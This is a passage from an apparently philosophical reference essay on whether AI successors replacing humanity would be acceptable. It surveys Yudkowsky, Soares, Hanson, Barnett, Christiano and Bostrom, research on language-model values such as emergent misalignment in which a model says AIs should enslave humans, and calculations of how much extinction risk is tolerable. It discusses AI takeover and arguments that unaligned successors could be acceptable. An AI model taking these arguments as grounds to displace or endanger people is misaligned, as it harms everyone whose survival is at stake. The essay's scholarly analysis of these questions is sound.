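| Human well-being counts double | Over 200 |
| Only goods that humans can value count, in the spirit of Agar | Over 250, if 40% of the successors' well-being comes from such goods |

The last row assumes that humans can value everything in the human future, so the successors need more than 100 units of goods that we can value too, such as freedom from pain. If they had none of these goods, no amount of well-being would be enough. That is hard to accept, because a trillion beings could be having a wonderful time and we would have no reason to be pleased for them. But Agar accepts that species may share some important experiences, so he needn't accept this conclusion.

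Cohen thinks a large enough gain can justify replacing something valuable, although he says we should still mourn what we lose. Williams names no gain that would be enough. He asks people to choose a side, and loyal people don't usually have in mind a gain that would make them switch.

Suppose you could save either one human you have never met or several kind, intelligent aliens from a burning building. The number of aliens it would take to change your mind is a rough measure of how partial you are to humans. If two would be enough, your partiality does little more than break ties. If you would save the human rather than five aliens, you are counting a human life as worth more than five of theirs. Very few people would try to defend saving the human over a thousand aliens, although they might do it if the human were their own child.

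The number of successors matters as well. Even if human well-being counts double, a population of successors three times as large as ours and just as happy would outweigh us. Machines that needed much less land and energy than we do might outnumber us by thousands to one. On the total view, this would outweigh any modest partiality toward humans. Their numbers would matter much less to someone who doubts that creating extra happy beings makes the world better.

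Refusing to be killed isn't in the table because it doesn't depend on how well the successors would live. Someone who believes in a right to life might make an exception to prevent an enormous disaster, but not merely to make room for happier beings.

Rudolf L's entitlement concerns what people may do, not which future is better, so it isn't in the table either. You can admit that a bigger family would benefit more from your house and still refuse to move. But owning a house doesn't entitle you to the whole town. People who want to keep raising human children on Earth are asking for much less than people who want every habitable planet in the galaxy to be human, and the first group can allow a very large number of machines to live elsewhere.

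## Would the successors we are likely to get have lives or aims worth valuing?

Some of the people most afraid of AI would welcome a galaxy in which machines live happily on planets that humans don't need. Yudkowsky, who wants AI development stopped, wrote in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that he had no problem with a future full of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't share and whose lives he could never understand. He thinks the future will look like that if things go right, but he doesn't expect machines to produce it by default.

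Two people can agree that a good successor is possible, and on what it would be like, but still disagree about whether to let machines take over. One thinks almost any mind clever enough to replace us would lead an interesting life or want worthwhile things, while the other thinks very few possible minds would, and that nobody yet knows how to build one of them on purpose.

### Leaving out one thing

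Yudkowsky claims that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless goals inherited in detail from human morals shape it. He counts the standards we use to revise our morals as part of them, so he allows for today's opinions to change. He reasons that we care about many separate things, and that losing just one could sometimes make the rest worthless.

His best-known example is boredom. He imagines an AI that shares nearly all our values but doesn't mind repetition. It works out the best possible experience, perhaps a perfect afternoon with friends, and replays it everywhere it can reach until the end of time. Nobody tires of it or learns anything, and nothing else ever happens.

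Another AI might value the feelings people enjoy without caring whether they correspond to anything real. It would constantly feel that it had made a great discovery or helped a friend, without having done either. A third might make real discoveries but experience nothing, so nobody would enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether such an AI is possible.

An intelligent mind has some reason to seek novelty, since it might otherwise miss better options, but Yudkowsky argues that this justifies only a limited amount of exploring. Suppose an AI scores experiences from 0 to 100, an untried one is equally likely to fall anywhere on that scale, and the AI has time for a million of them. Once it has found one that scores 99.9, trying a new one instead of repeating it loses about 50 points on average. The new one has a one in a thousand chance of being better, by about 0.05 points on average,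 so the expected gain over a million repetitions is also about 50 points. The AI then has no reason to look further, so it would spend about a thousand tries finding an experience that good and the other 999,000 repeating it.

Some critics answer that a superintelligence would have a better version of boredom than ours, because learning more is useful for almost any goal. That seems right for an AI with rivals in a changing world, which would fall behind if it stopped exploring. But an AI that explores only because exploring is useful would stop when there was nothing useful left to find.

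Repetition is also hard to define. *In Praise of Boredom*, a companion essay by Yudkowsky, points out that we don't mind obeying the same laws of physics every day, but we would soon tire of playing one level of Super Mario Brothers, even if the colours changed slightly each time. An AI that counted every new colour as a novelty would never be bored, and we would think it had misunderstood what makes an experience new.

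Whether leaving out one value makes a future worthless depends partly on how values combine. Suppose we score a future from 0 to 10 for pleasure, for variety and for contact with reality, and the endless afternoon gets 10, 0 and 10. Adding the scores gives 20 out of 30, which is quite good, but multiplying them gives 0. Multiplying seems right for consciousness, since a pleasure nobody feels is not a pleasure. It is less clearly right for variety, because the first perfect afternoon was surely worth having. People who hold the total view and think only pleasure matters should find the endless afternoon wonderful, although many would take this as a reason to doubt that only pleasure matters.

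The example also depends on a single AI that controls everything and pursues its goal without limit. If power were divided among thousands of AIs, each missing a different value, the resulting civilisation might be very odd but not empty of value.

### Tolerance as a human value

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, wrote *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023) for people who think that fear of AI is prejudice against non-human minds. He says he would count it as a win if weird artificial minds had their own weird kinds of fun, but he thinks the AIs we are on track to build won't have any.

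He illustrates this with a first meeting between humans and the drones of an alien ant queen. The drones say they would like to kill everyone and take our resources, but we are too powerful, so they would rather trade. The humans are puzzled because the queen is sentient, and they assume all sentient beings come to respect one another, but the drones reply, "No, that's a you thing".

We want other people to have ice cream they like, even if it isn't our favourite flavour, and many of us would want aliens to get whatever they enjoy. Soares thinks critics hear him asking for an AI that likes vanilla, when he is asking for one that wants everybody to have ice cream. This wish is broader than a taste for vanilla, but some minds still lack it, and an ant queen would not gain it just because we felt kindly towards her.

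In another of his stories, an engineer comforts himself that an AI's values will at least be complex. The AI then burns every living thing for fuel, including the children of distant aliens, and fills galaxies with puppet shows. The shows are complex, since no two puppets ever make the same speech, but they have no audience.

*Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, draws a comparison with the paradox of tolerance. A tolerant society can include some intolerant members, but it can't give one of them absolute power and remain tolerant. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares would be happy for a future civilisation to contain a few minds that care nothing for variety or sentience, but not for such a mind to rule it. They also think that a future locked into twenty-first-century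 values would be dystopian, and that people should build superintelligence one day, after learning much more about how to do it.

Soares is right that a value doesn't spread to other minds just because it is generous. That answers anyone who thinks tolerance comes automatically with intelligence, but it doesn't show that the AIs we build will lack tolerance, and he says he isn't trying to prove that in the essay. We should expect an AI picked at random from all possible minds to be something like the ant queen or worse. But companies train AIs on human writing to do human work, which might make tolerance more likely.

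### Minds made from human materials

Hanson argues that AIs will resemble us because they will do human jobs, and he applies this argument to their values too. In Quillette, he says that AIs will have more or less the values that companies and customers choose. Carlsmith notes that when people ask Hanson whether he would mind AIs turning the universe into paperclips, he similarly replies that he doesn't think their values will be that alien.

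Employers mostly test for good conduct at work, which is weak evidence of what someone would do with unlimited money and no boss. A reliable accountant might spend a fortune on orphanages or on luxuries. Hanson expects AIs to multiply until their wages barely cover the cost of running them. Such lives might still be good if the AIs enjoyed their work, but an AI could be employable without enjoying its work.

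Matthew Barnett, who researches the economics of AI, argues in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) that even an AI that didn't want what we want would probably share many of our concepts and some of our concerns, because AIs learn from an enormous amount of human culture. He thinks many people assume an unaligned future would be worthless because they picture a paperclip maximiser, or something else with random desires.

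He also thinks people compare unaligned AIs with unrealistically noble humans. An aligned AI would help people get what they want, which for most is comfort, status and a good life for their families. Few care much about maximising the happiness in the universe. So someone who wants to maximise happiness, whoever has it, can't assume that a galaxy run to satisfy humans would contain more of it than one run by unaligned AIs.

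Barnett considers the objection that humans are certainly conscious, while unaligned AIs might have, for example, only a 70% chance of being conscious. On the total view, that reduces the expected value of AI lives by 30%, but they would make up the difference if they were 50% better than ours. Barnett suggests that more sophisticated minds might be more conscious than we are, but they might also be less, and he finds no clear answer. He concludes that alignment work is plausibly neutral on the total view. But he thinks it is clearly good for people now alive and for the survival of the species, so his argument does not support letting AIs kill us.

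One critic who replied to *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* expects most future beings to exist for reasons other than economic production. The critic expects that people would become more altruistic if they thought hard about what to do with the galaxy. Altruists might create good lives on purpose, while an unaligned AI might create them only when it needed workers. This hope is reasonable, but it depends on a great deal of thinking that people might not do.

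Human culture might also teach AIs some kindness, as Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested in the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. People care at least slightly about what cows and fish want, although cows and fish have no power over us. Christiano sees no good argument that AIs would care too little about weaker creatures to spare them even a trillionth of the universe's resources. He still thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people.

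Soares doubts that humans are kind in quite this way. He might spend five dollars to give all fish what they want, but he would rather spend the money on turning them into beings who could learn what friendship means, even though the fish might not welcome the change. Christiano replied that most people who wanted to help would ask the creatures first, and would stop if the creatures hated the idea. Another commenter pointed out that an AI with a trace of kindness might also have a trace of cruelty, in which case humans might be better off if it ignored them.

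Christiano may be right that an AI would have a trace of kindness toward us, but that would do more for us than for the rest of the universe. If an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on keeping humans comfortable and the rest on puppet shows, we would survive, but almost all of the future would still be puppet shows.

Christiano also complains that Soares doesn't properly engage with people like Hanson and Sutton. He summarizes their view as follows: paperclips and endless repetition make us doubt that we should respect the AIs we build, but only because these outcomes are so sterile. It is very unrealistic, on this view, to expect AIs to produce anything like them. This is a fair warning against arguing from exaggerated examples, but it would be more convincing if we knew what aims real AIs have.

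### What language models seem to want

Researchers have begun to measure the values that language models express. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and then gave each outcome the score that best predicted the choices. The larger models' choices fit a single ranking more closely. The models' developers would not have approved of some of the preferences this revealed. GPT-4o's choices, for instance, implied that lives in some countries were worth several times as much as lives in the United States.

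A model may answer one kind of question consistently without having a lasting preference. In another 2025 study, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that trivial differences in how they presented questions about cultural values changed models' answers. People's answers also vary with wording, but we can tell from how they live that they care about their children.

*Values in the Wild* (Huang et al., 2025) used real conversations instead of questionnaires. Anthropic's Claude models sorted through about 300,000 exchanges between Claude and its users, and the study listed 3,307 values that Claude had expressed. The most common were the virtues of a good assistant, such as helpfulness, professionalism and transparency. Hanson would have predicted this, since companies select for these traits. The results only show how Claude behaves when someone wants help.

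These values can also change easily. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The examples didn't mention ethics. Afterwards the model gave alarming answers to about a fifth of a set of unrelated questions, and sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans. We wouldn't expect a person's values to change this much after taking a job writing shoddy software. The model's original values may have been real, but the experiment shows that a small change in training can replace them, and a successor would go through many such changes.

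In May 2025, Anthropic reported that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely with each other, they usually drifted into discussing consciousness and then into expressions of gratitude and cosmic unity, sometimes ending in near silence. This bears a little on Yudkowsky's example of boredom, because most people would have grown bored and changed the subject. But these were short conversations between systems trained to be agreeable, so we can't tell from them how either copy would behave over a much longer time.

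These researchers could not have measured what an AI would want if it had no users and nobody could retrain it, because no AI has been in that position. An AI's aims seem unlikely to be purely random, since the values that models express are recognisably human. But the evidence doesn't show whether those values would survive further training or more power.

### When would it be all right not to align an AI?

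In his 2018 post "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?", Christiano asked which AIs would make good successors even if they weren't trying to do what we want. He called this perhaps the most important question in moral philosophy, because we might have to answer it before we could get any help from advanced AI.

Christiano argued that we should distinguish between an AI that can be harmed and an AI whose wishes we would be glad to see fulfilled. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, another writer's guide to his post, uses cats as a comparison. A cat can suffer, so we shouldn't hurt it, but nobody would want to reorganise the galaxy around what cats want. A paperclip maximiser might likewise be conscious and deserve decent treatment, but still be a dreadful choice to run the universe. An AI that felt nothing, however, might want to create a world full of happy people.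 Christiano thinks aims matter much more than experience in the long run, because a successor's aims determine what else will exist.

To show that a good unaligned successor is conceivable, he described a deliberately far-fetched plan. We would simulate the Earth on a computer until evolution produced a civilisation slightly less mature than ours, then show its people the real world and give them control of it. They would not be trying to do what we want, but they would have evolved, as we did, and many of us would rather leave them the universe than leave it empty. We could first test whether they were decent, for example by seeing whether they would do the same for a civilisation they had simulated.

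A commenter doubted that we could predict this, since we know so little about how alien societies would behave. Another said that if we would be glad to see these beings inherit the world, they must share our values, so the example shows successful alignment. Christiano was using "alignment" more narrowly, to mean trying to do what a particular person wants. You might trust your best friend with your children even though she is not aligned with you in that sense.

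Even so, Christiano preferred to build an aligned AI. If it does what we want, we can decide later whether to hand the world over to a successor. If we hand it over to an unaligned successor now and that turns out badly, we can't undo it. People who think a good successor would be wonderful can accept this argument too, because waiting would only delay that successor.

In its essay, Forethought is less worried about AIs whose idea of the good looks strange to us. It points out that human values will probably change a great deal anyway, and that a handover only has to be better than the alternative, which may be far from ideal. It also suggests a compromise in which present human values govern our part of space while AIs use distant regions to create as much value as possible. This would limit the damage if the AIs were wrong about what is valuable, as long as they kept to their own regions.

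### Individuals, art and curiosity

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says he would accept AI successors on certain conditions and explains why each might not be met. He begins with a happy story in which AIs resembling R2-D2 set off across the galaxy, remember us fondly, argue about politics and build monuments to great robots of the past. In his unhappy story, a cloud of tiny machines turns everything into paperclips, including all records that we existed. He expects something in between, and whether he would call it a catastrophe depends on which details it shares with each story.

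He would like there to be many distinct individuals. Millions of copies of a chatbot already run at once, which looks promising, but he isn't sure that many of them working together would be more like a nation than a hive mind. The difference would matter even to someone who cared only about total happiness, because it is unclear whether a million copies having exactly the same thought would be a million experiences or one. Friendship also needs at least two people, who probably have to be different enough to surprise each other.

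Alexander thinks we can rely on some kinds of curiosity, since even a paperclip maximiser has to study physics to build better paperclip machines. Art is less certain. People may make it partly to show off to one another, and music may be an accidental by-product of how our brains work. A mind that didn't need to impress anybody, or that didn't have our accidents, might never make art or music. Training that ruthlessly optimised an AI for one task might also remove any artistic habits it had picked up from us.

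Alexander doesn't expect merging with machines to ensure that our successors keep our habits. He compares it to implanting swords in people's arms, which surgeons could have done but nobody wanted. He also points to chess, where for about ten years after a computer beat the world champion, a grandmaster and a computer together could beat a computer alone. Then computers improved until the grandmaster had nothing to add. If merging follows the same pattern, merged minds would soon lose to pure AIs and would not inherit the world.

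One fear is that competition will strip minds of everything that doesn't help them win. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), Millidge looks to nature for evidence of whether fierce competition does this. He grants that plankton, which have long competed for sunlight in a nearly uniform ocean, look like pure maximisers of reproduction. But competition also produced birds, which play, and humans, who write poems, so its results must depend on the conditions.

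A reply in *When does competition lead to recognisable values?* accepts that competing AIs might cooperate, but doubts that this would be worth much. It argues that AIs that work together only while it benefits them will betray each other once it doesn't, and that this isn't friendship. Nor would a sufficiently capable AI need curiosity or play, because it could work out what was worth learning and then learn it. The reply sets a high standard for friendship, since many human friendships began because someone needed practical help. We evolved affection because it was useful, and came to value it for its own sake. AIs might do the same, but the fact that cooperation is useful doesn't guarantee that they will.

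### A Disneyland with no children

Consciousness is the condition that matters most to Alexander, who thinks its disappearance from the universe might be a total loss. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined a "Disneyland with no children", a society more advanced than anything on Earth and full of economic miracles, in which nobody is conscious and so nobody benefits.

Whether that could happen depends on whether intelligence requires experience. Alexander hopes that anything clever enough to outcompete us would be at least as conscious as we are, but he notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and AIs have nothing like them. Soares tries to separate intelligence from experience with an imaginary time machine. It tries a random series of actions, checks whether the world has filled up with paperclips, and if not, goes back and tries another. The series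 that eventually succeeds would look like a brilliant plan to anyone watching, even though the machine didn't plan or feel anything.

The example shows that something with a time machine could achieve difficult goals without experience. Real AIs have to get their results by processing information, as we do, and some kinds of processing may bring experience with them. But Alexander's condition requires lives that are good as well as conscious, and some of these experiences might be bad. Pain helps animals avoid injury, and an AI that didn't care about suffering might build workers that felt pain if this made them work better.

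Scientists have no agreed test for consciousness in machines, so most assessments start from theories about human brains. Butlin, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Indicators of Consciousness in AI Systems*, recommend listing the features that leading theories connect with consciousness and checking which of them an AI has. An AI with more of these features is a better candidate for consciousness. But an AI could have every feature and still not be conscious if the theories have all missed something necessary that brains have and computers don't.

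One of these theories holds that the brain has many specialised processes working separately, and that we become conscious of something when a "global workspace" makes it available to all of them at once. For example, you don't notice the hum of the fridge until it stops, and then you can talk about it, remember it and get up to look. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported a workspace-like structure in a language model. If the theory is right, that makes the model a more serious candidate for consciousness. But the finding concerns how the model organises information, and the theory is disputed. In 2025, a large experiment on human volunteers produced results that didn't fit the workspace theory or its main rival, integrated information theory, very well. Integrated information theory implies that ordinary digital computers aren't conscious, whatever program they run.

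In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested whether Claude models can observe their own workings by inserting the internal pattern for a particular concept and asking whether they noticed anything unusual. The best models noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. This is better evidence than asking a model how it feels, because the experimenter knows the right answer. But the ability to report on an internal state doesn't show that a system feels anything, since a car can also report that it is low on oil.

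Models' statements about their feelings are harder to use as evidence. Models learned language from people, who often describe their feelings, and companies then trained them further on how to answer questions about themselves. A model might therefore produce statements that it is happy, or that it has no feelings, whether or not it was conscious.

Public opinion can't settle the matter either. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) found that one in five American adults in 2023 believed some AI systems were already sentient, meaning able to have good or bad experiences. The share had risen since 2021, a period in which ChatGPT was released and a Google engineer lost his job after insisting that a chatbot was sentient. Anthis and colleagues treat sentience as a label that people give to things, so they did not try to determine whether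 the one in five were right.

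## How much risk of extinction could it be rational to accept?

People who expect AI successors to lead good lives would see human extinction as a smaller loss than people who expect AI to fill the galaxy with paperclips, so they can reasonably accept more risk in building advanced AI. How much more depends on what AI would do for people now alive and on how much later generations count.

### A threshold

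The formula below is this reference's own illustration, not a published result. It uses four quantities:

- *v* is the value of present people's lives without advanced AI.
- *g* is what AI would add to those lives if it went well.
- *F* is the value of later generations.
- *s* is the share of *F* that successors would supply if humans died out.

If nobody builds AI, the world is worth *v* + *F*. If somebody builds it and humans survive, the world is worth *v* + *g* + *F*. If AI kills everyone, only *sF* is left. With a chance *p* of extinction, building AI beats not building it when

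(1 − *p*)(*v* + *g* + *F*) + *psF* > *v* + *F*

which simplifies to

*p* < *g* / (*v* + *g* + (1 − *s*)*F*)

The formula assumes that *F* is the same with or without AI if humans survive, and that not building AI carries no risk. It also counts killing people only as a loss of well-being, ignoring their right not to be killed.

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, suggests a value of 6 for *v*. Americans typically value a year of life at around $250,000, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption.

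Suppose AI would make everyone ten times richer. Economists often assume logarithmic utility, meaning that every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. A tenfold rise then adds 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. Many economists think the value of extra money falls faster than that as people get richer. With a relative risk aversion of 2, each doubling adds half as much well-being as the one before, and a tenfold rise adds only 0.9.

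| Value of extra income | *F* | *s* | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0 | any | 28% |
| Logarithmic | 1,000 | 0 | 0.23% |
| Logarithmic | 1,000 | 0.9 | 2.1% |
| Logarithmic | 1,000 | 1 | 28% |
| Risk aversion of 2 | 0 | any | 13% |

The last figure cannot exceed 14.3%, however much incomes rise, because with a risk aversion of 2 even infinite wealth would raise people's utility only from 6 to 7.

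Setting *F* at 1,000 means that later generations matter about 170 times as much as everyone now alive, which is low by the standards of the total view. In Parfit's billion-year future, with about twelve million later people for each person now alive, *F* would be about 75 million, and the highest acceptable risk would be about one in 33 million.

### How successors change the answer

A person who doesn't count later generations and a person who thinks machines would replace them perfectly both accept a 28% risk. What the successors are like makes no difference on a person-affecting view, because *F* is zero, but it matters a great deal to anyone who gives *F* a lot of weight.

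But successors have to be very good to make much difference. Successors who would supply half of what later humans would have supplied raise the acceptable risk only from 0.23% to 0.45%. Uncertainty also limits the increase, because *s* is an average over the successors we might get. Someone who sees a 20% chance of successors as good as humans, and an 80% chance of worthless ones, should accept a risk of 0.28%.

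The relevant successors are also the ones that would exist if AI had killed us. An AI that kills eight billion people probably cares less about anyone's well-being than one that spares them. So even people who are optimistic about AIs in general should use a lower *s* here.

The formula gives a strange answer if successors would be better than us, as Shiller believes they could be. Suppose they would produce 0.6% more value than later human generations. With *F* at 1,000, the extra value is 6 units, equal to the value of the lives of everyone now alive. According to the formula, we should then build the AI even if it is certain to kill us. Shiller doesn't want to kill anyone. Most people would conclude that the formula leaves out something important, such as the right to life.

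### Jones's models

Jones asks how long we should run an AI that makes us richer but might kill us. In his first model, each year of running it raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He says the risk figures are made up. Since a year of life is worth six years' consumption, the 1% risk is as bad as a 6% cut in consumption. The 10% gain is larger, so we should start running the AI.

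As people get richer, they value their lives more relative to a further 10% of consumption. We should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. With logarithmic utility, that point comes after 40 years. People would then be 55 times richer if they survived, but there would be a one in three chance that everybody had died. With a risk aversion of 2, we should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%.

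If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, we should never start, because the risk costs 12% of consumption and the gain is still 10%. So a small change in a made-up number changes the answer from gambling for 40 years to not gambling.

In his second model, the whole risk comes at once, when people first use the AI. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking:

| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite income | 10% growth and half the death rate |
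|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 (logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a risk aversion of 2, infinite income justifies a risk of only 7.1%, half the limit of 14.3% in the illustration. The limit is lower because people in Jones's model would get 2% richer every year without AI, so AI adds less to their lives. With exactly logarithmic utility, infinite income would justify any risk short of certain death. Jones finds that unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer the lower rows.

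Longer life changes the result much more than money does. In the last column, AI halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Jones assumes that extra years of life don't lose value the way extra goods do. Most people, for example, value a second car less than their first. He also points out that dying in an AI catastrophe and dying of cancer are the same kind of loss, so curing cancer can directly offset some risk of an AI catastrophe.

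### Bostrom's risky operation

Longer life also drives the result in a working paper by Bostrom (2026), *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like having a risky operation for an otherwise fatal disease than like playing Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day and that everyone now alive will die within decades if nothing changes. He considers only the interests of people who already exist.

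In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence went well, it would cure ageing and keep everyone's chance of dying each year as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the AI kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which is true for any risk below 97.1%.

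The threshold falls quickly if the medical benefits are smaller. If people could expect 60 more years instead of 40, it would be 33.3%. By the same method, the threshold would be 11% if AI added only five years.

In the model, the thousandth extra year also counts as much as the first, so a coin toss between doubling your remaining years and dying at once is a fair bet, although Bostrom admits that few people would take it. In later versions he gives distant years less weight. If people care 3% less about each year than about the one before, the threshold in the simplest model falls from 97% to about 44%, which is still a very high risk.

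Bostrom says that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy, and that he doesn't think the interests of existing people are all that matters.

### The people who come later

That restriction drew the strongest objections from online commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One compared it to advising someone who wants to live and doesn't mind killing others to do so. The same commenter argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have staked everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

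Bostrom replied that it is useful to work out what one part of morality implies before combining it with the rest. He also thinks governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. That may be true, but a government that gives future people a little weight is very different from one that gives them none. If later generations count 170 times as much as present people, as in the illustration, Bostrom's threshold falls from 97% to about 17%.

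Another reader pointed out that people alive today want things that a count of their years of life leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. This is close to Scheffler's point that we rely on others to come after us. So even someone who cares only about existing people can't set *F* to zero. If people alive today cared about humanity's survival as much as about their own lives, *F* would be 6, and the first threshold in the illustration would fall from 28% to 16%.

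But counting later generations doesn't always favour caution. Jones found that if AI halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future can justify an extinction risk of over 90%, because never building AI would deprive every later generation of longer lives too. In the illustration, *F* would grow rather than stay the same if AI went well.

This argument works only if those generations need us to take the risk now. If our grandchildren could build a safer AI, they and their descendants could have long lives anyway.

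### Waiting for better odds

Jones accepts that it may be best to wait while the risk can still be reduced, and says that calculations like his apply once it can't. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's model to allow for pauses and safety research. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, Houlden found that a pause was worthwhile in some cases.

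Bostrom works out how long present people should wait before launching AI. Suppose AI launched today would have a 20% chance of killing everyone, and research reduces that risk by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by two percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and each of them would have had an 80% chance of a very long life, so waiting also lowers the average person's chance of a very long life by about two points. In his model, the best wait is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait is a little over nine years, when the risk has fallen to about 19%.

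Faster research makes a much bigger difference. If it halved the risk every year, the best wait would be 2.6 years if the risk started at 20%, and 3.9 years if it started at 50%. In both cases, the risk would have fallen to about 3% by then.

Bostrom also expects researchers to learn the most once they have the finished system to study. He therefore suggests moving quickly until we can build it, then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. He warns that a badly run pause could push the work into secret military projects or turn into a permanent ban. These risks are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are, so we can't tell whether they outweigh the benefits of pausing.

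The case for waiting is much stronger if later generations count. With *F* at 1,000 and no successors, cutting the risk by a quarter of a percentage point would be enough to justify a delay so long that nobody now alive benefits from AI. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that very long delays could be best for humanity if they made its survival more likely.

However, humanity also faces other risks while it waits. Suppose there is a 1% chance that something other than AI, such as an engineered plague, will wipe us out, and that safe AI would prevent it. The acceptable risk in the illustration then rises from 0.23% to about 1.2%. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger from AI against other dangers in this way. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

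*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. This suggests that many people in the field think the extra time would be worth having, though it doesn't show that a delay would make AI safer.

### The people who would take the risk with us

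A patient who agrees to a risky operation risks only her own life, but whoever launches a superintelligence risks everyone's. The people at risk also have different amounts to gain. Bostrom says that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable.

The differences can be large. If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, Bostrom's simplest waiting model implies that someone with eight years left to live should want to launch once the risk has fallen to 54%, while someone with sixty years left should want to wait until it is 13%. Launching on the first person's schedule would expose the second to about four times the risk she should accept.

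The acceptable risk also depends on income. With a risk aversion of 2, a tenfold rise in income would justify a 13% risk of extinction for an average American, but a 26% risk for someone who consumes half as much. Poorer people might still refuse the gamble, since they also have children and may reasonably doubt that they would get their share of the gains.

The people who decide may have the most to gain. Bostrom notes that participants in a successful launch could get a disproportionate share of the profit and glory. Binder found that selfish people who want to survive should accept even greater risks than would be rational for humanity as a whole. So a developer's willingness to risk his own life isn't good evidence that the risk is acceptable for everyone else.

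The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who replied to Bostrom in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances, even though he might benefit from faster progress. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

### What researchers think the risk is

AI Impacts, a research group, has run the largest series of surveys on the risk, questioning AI researchers four times since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main figures from the latest results, released in September 2026. The median researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10%. The average was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

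The median had been 5% in the previous survey, for which Grace, Stewart and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in late 2023 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Still, 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

Researchers answered the new survey in December 2024, so its results are older than its publication date suggests. Only about 10% of those invited replied, and the analysis used 1,580 replies. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the journals and conferences that AI Impacts used to find researchers to invite.

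Some of those researchers have since given public estimates. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also quotes him as saying that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

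If building AI carried a 10% risk of extinction, it would still be worthwhile on several of the assumptions above. That risk is below the 28% and 13% thresholds for people who don't count later generations, Jones's 29% for an AI that halves the death rate, and far below Bostrom's 97%. But it is about twice Jones's 4.9% limit for an AI that only makes us richer, assuming a risk aversion of 2, and more than forty times the 0.23% limit for someone who sets *F* at 1,000 and expects no worthwhile successors.

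The average may be a better guide than the median. If half of your advisers say a bridge is perfectly safe and the other half say it has a 40% chance of collapsing, and you trust them equally, you should act as if the chance is 20%. Likewise, someone who trusted all the researchers equally would put the risk at about 18%. That is above the 13% threshold, so for someone with a risk aversion of 2, even a tenfold rise in income would no longer justify the risk.

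On the other hand, the survey question covers more than extinction. If humanity lost control of the future but people still lived decent lives, those alive today would lose much less than the formula assumes. The chance of extinction alone must be lower than the survey figure, but the reported results don't show how much lower.

Some experts doubt that such numbers mean much. In the Scripps News article *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, and the article notes that the predictions contain few details. Grace and colleagues also warn that AI researchers may have no special skill at forecasting and that their answers aren't a reliable guide to the truth.

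These are good reasons not to treat 10% as a measurement, but they don't show that the risk is low. Someone who gives a lot of weight to later generations and expects nothing of value to replace them would need to be confident that the risk was well below 1% before accepting it.

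## What do most people think, and whose consent would be needed?

Whether a 10% risk of extinction looks worth taking depends mostly on how much later generations count, which philosophers disagree about. Everyone alive would share the risk, so it is worth asking people who have never read any philosophy. Their answers bear on whether anyone could claim to have people's agreement to replace humanity or gamble with its survival, though they can't show whether extinction would be bad.

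### Counting the dead

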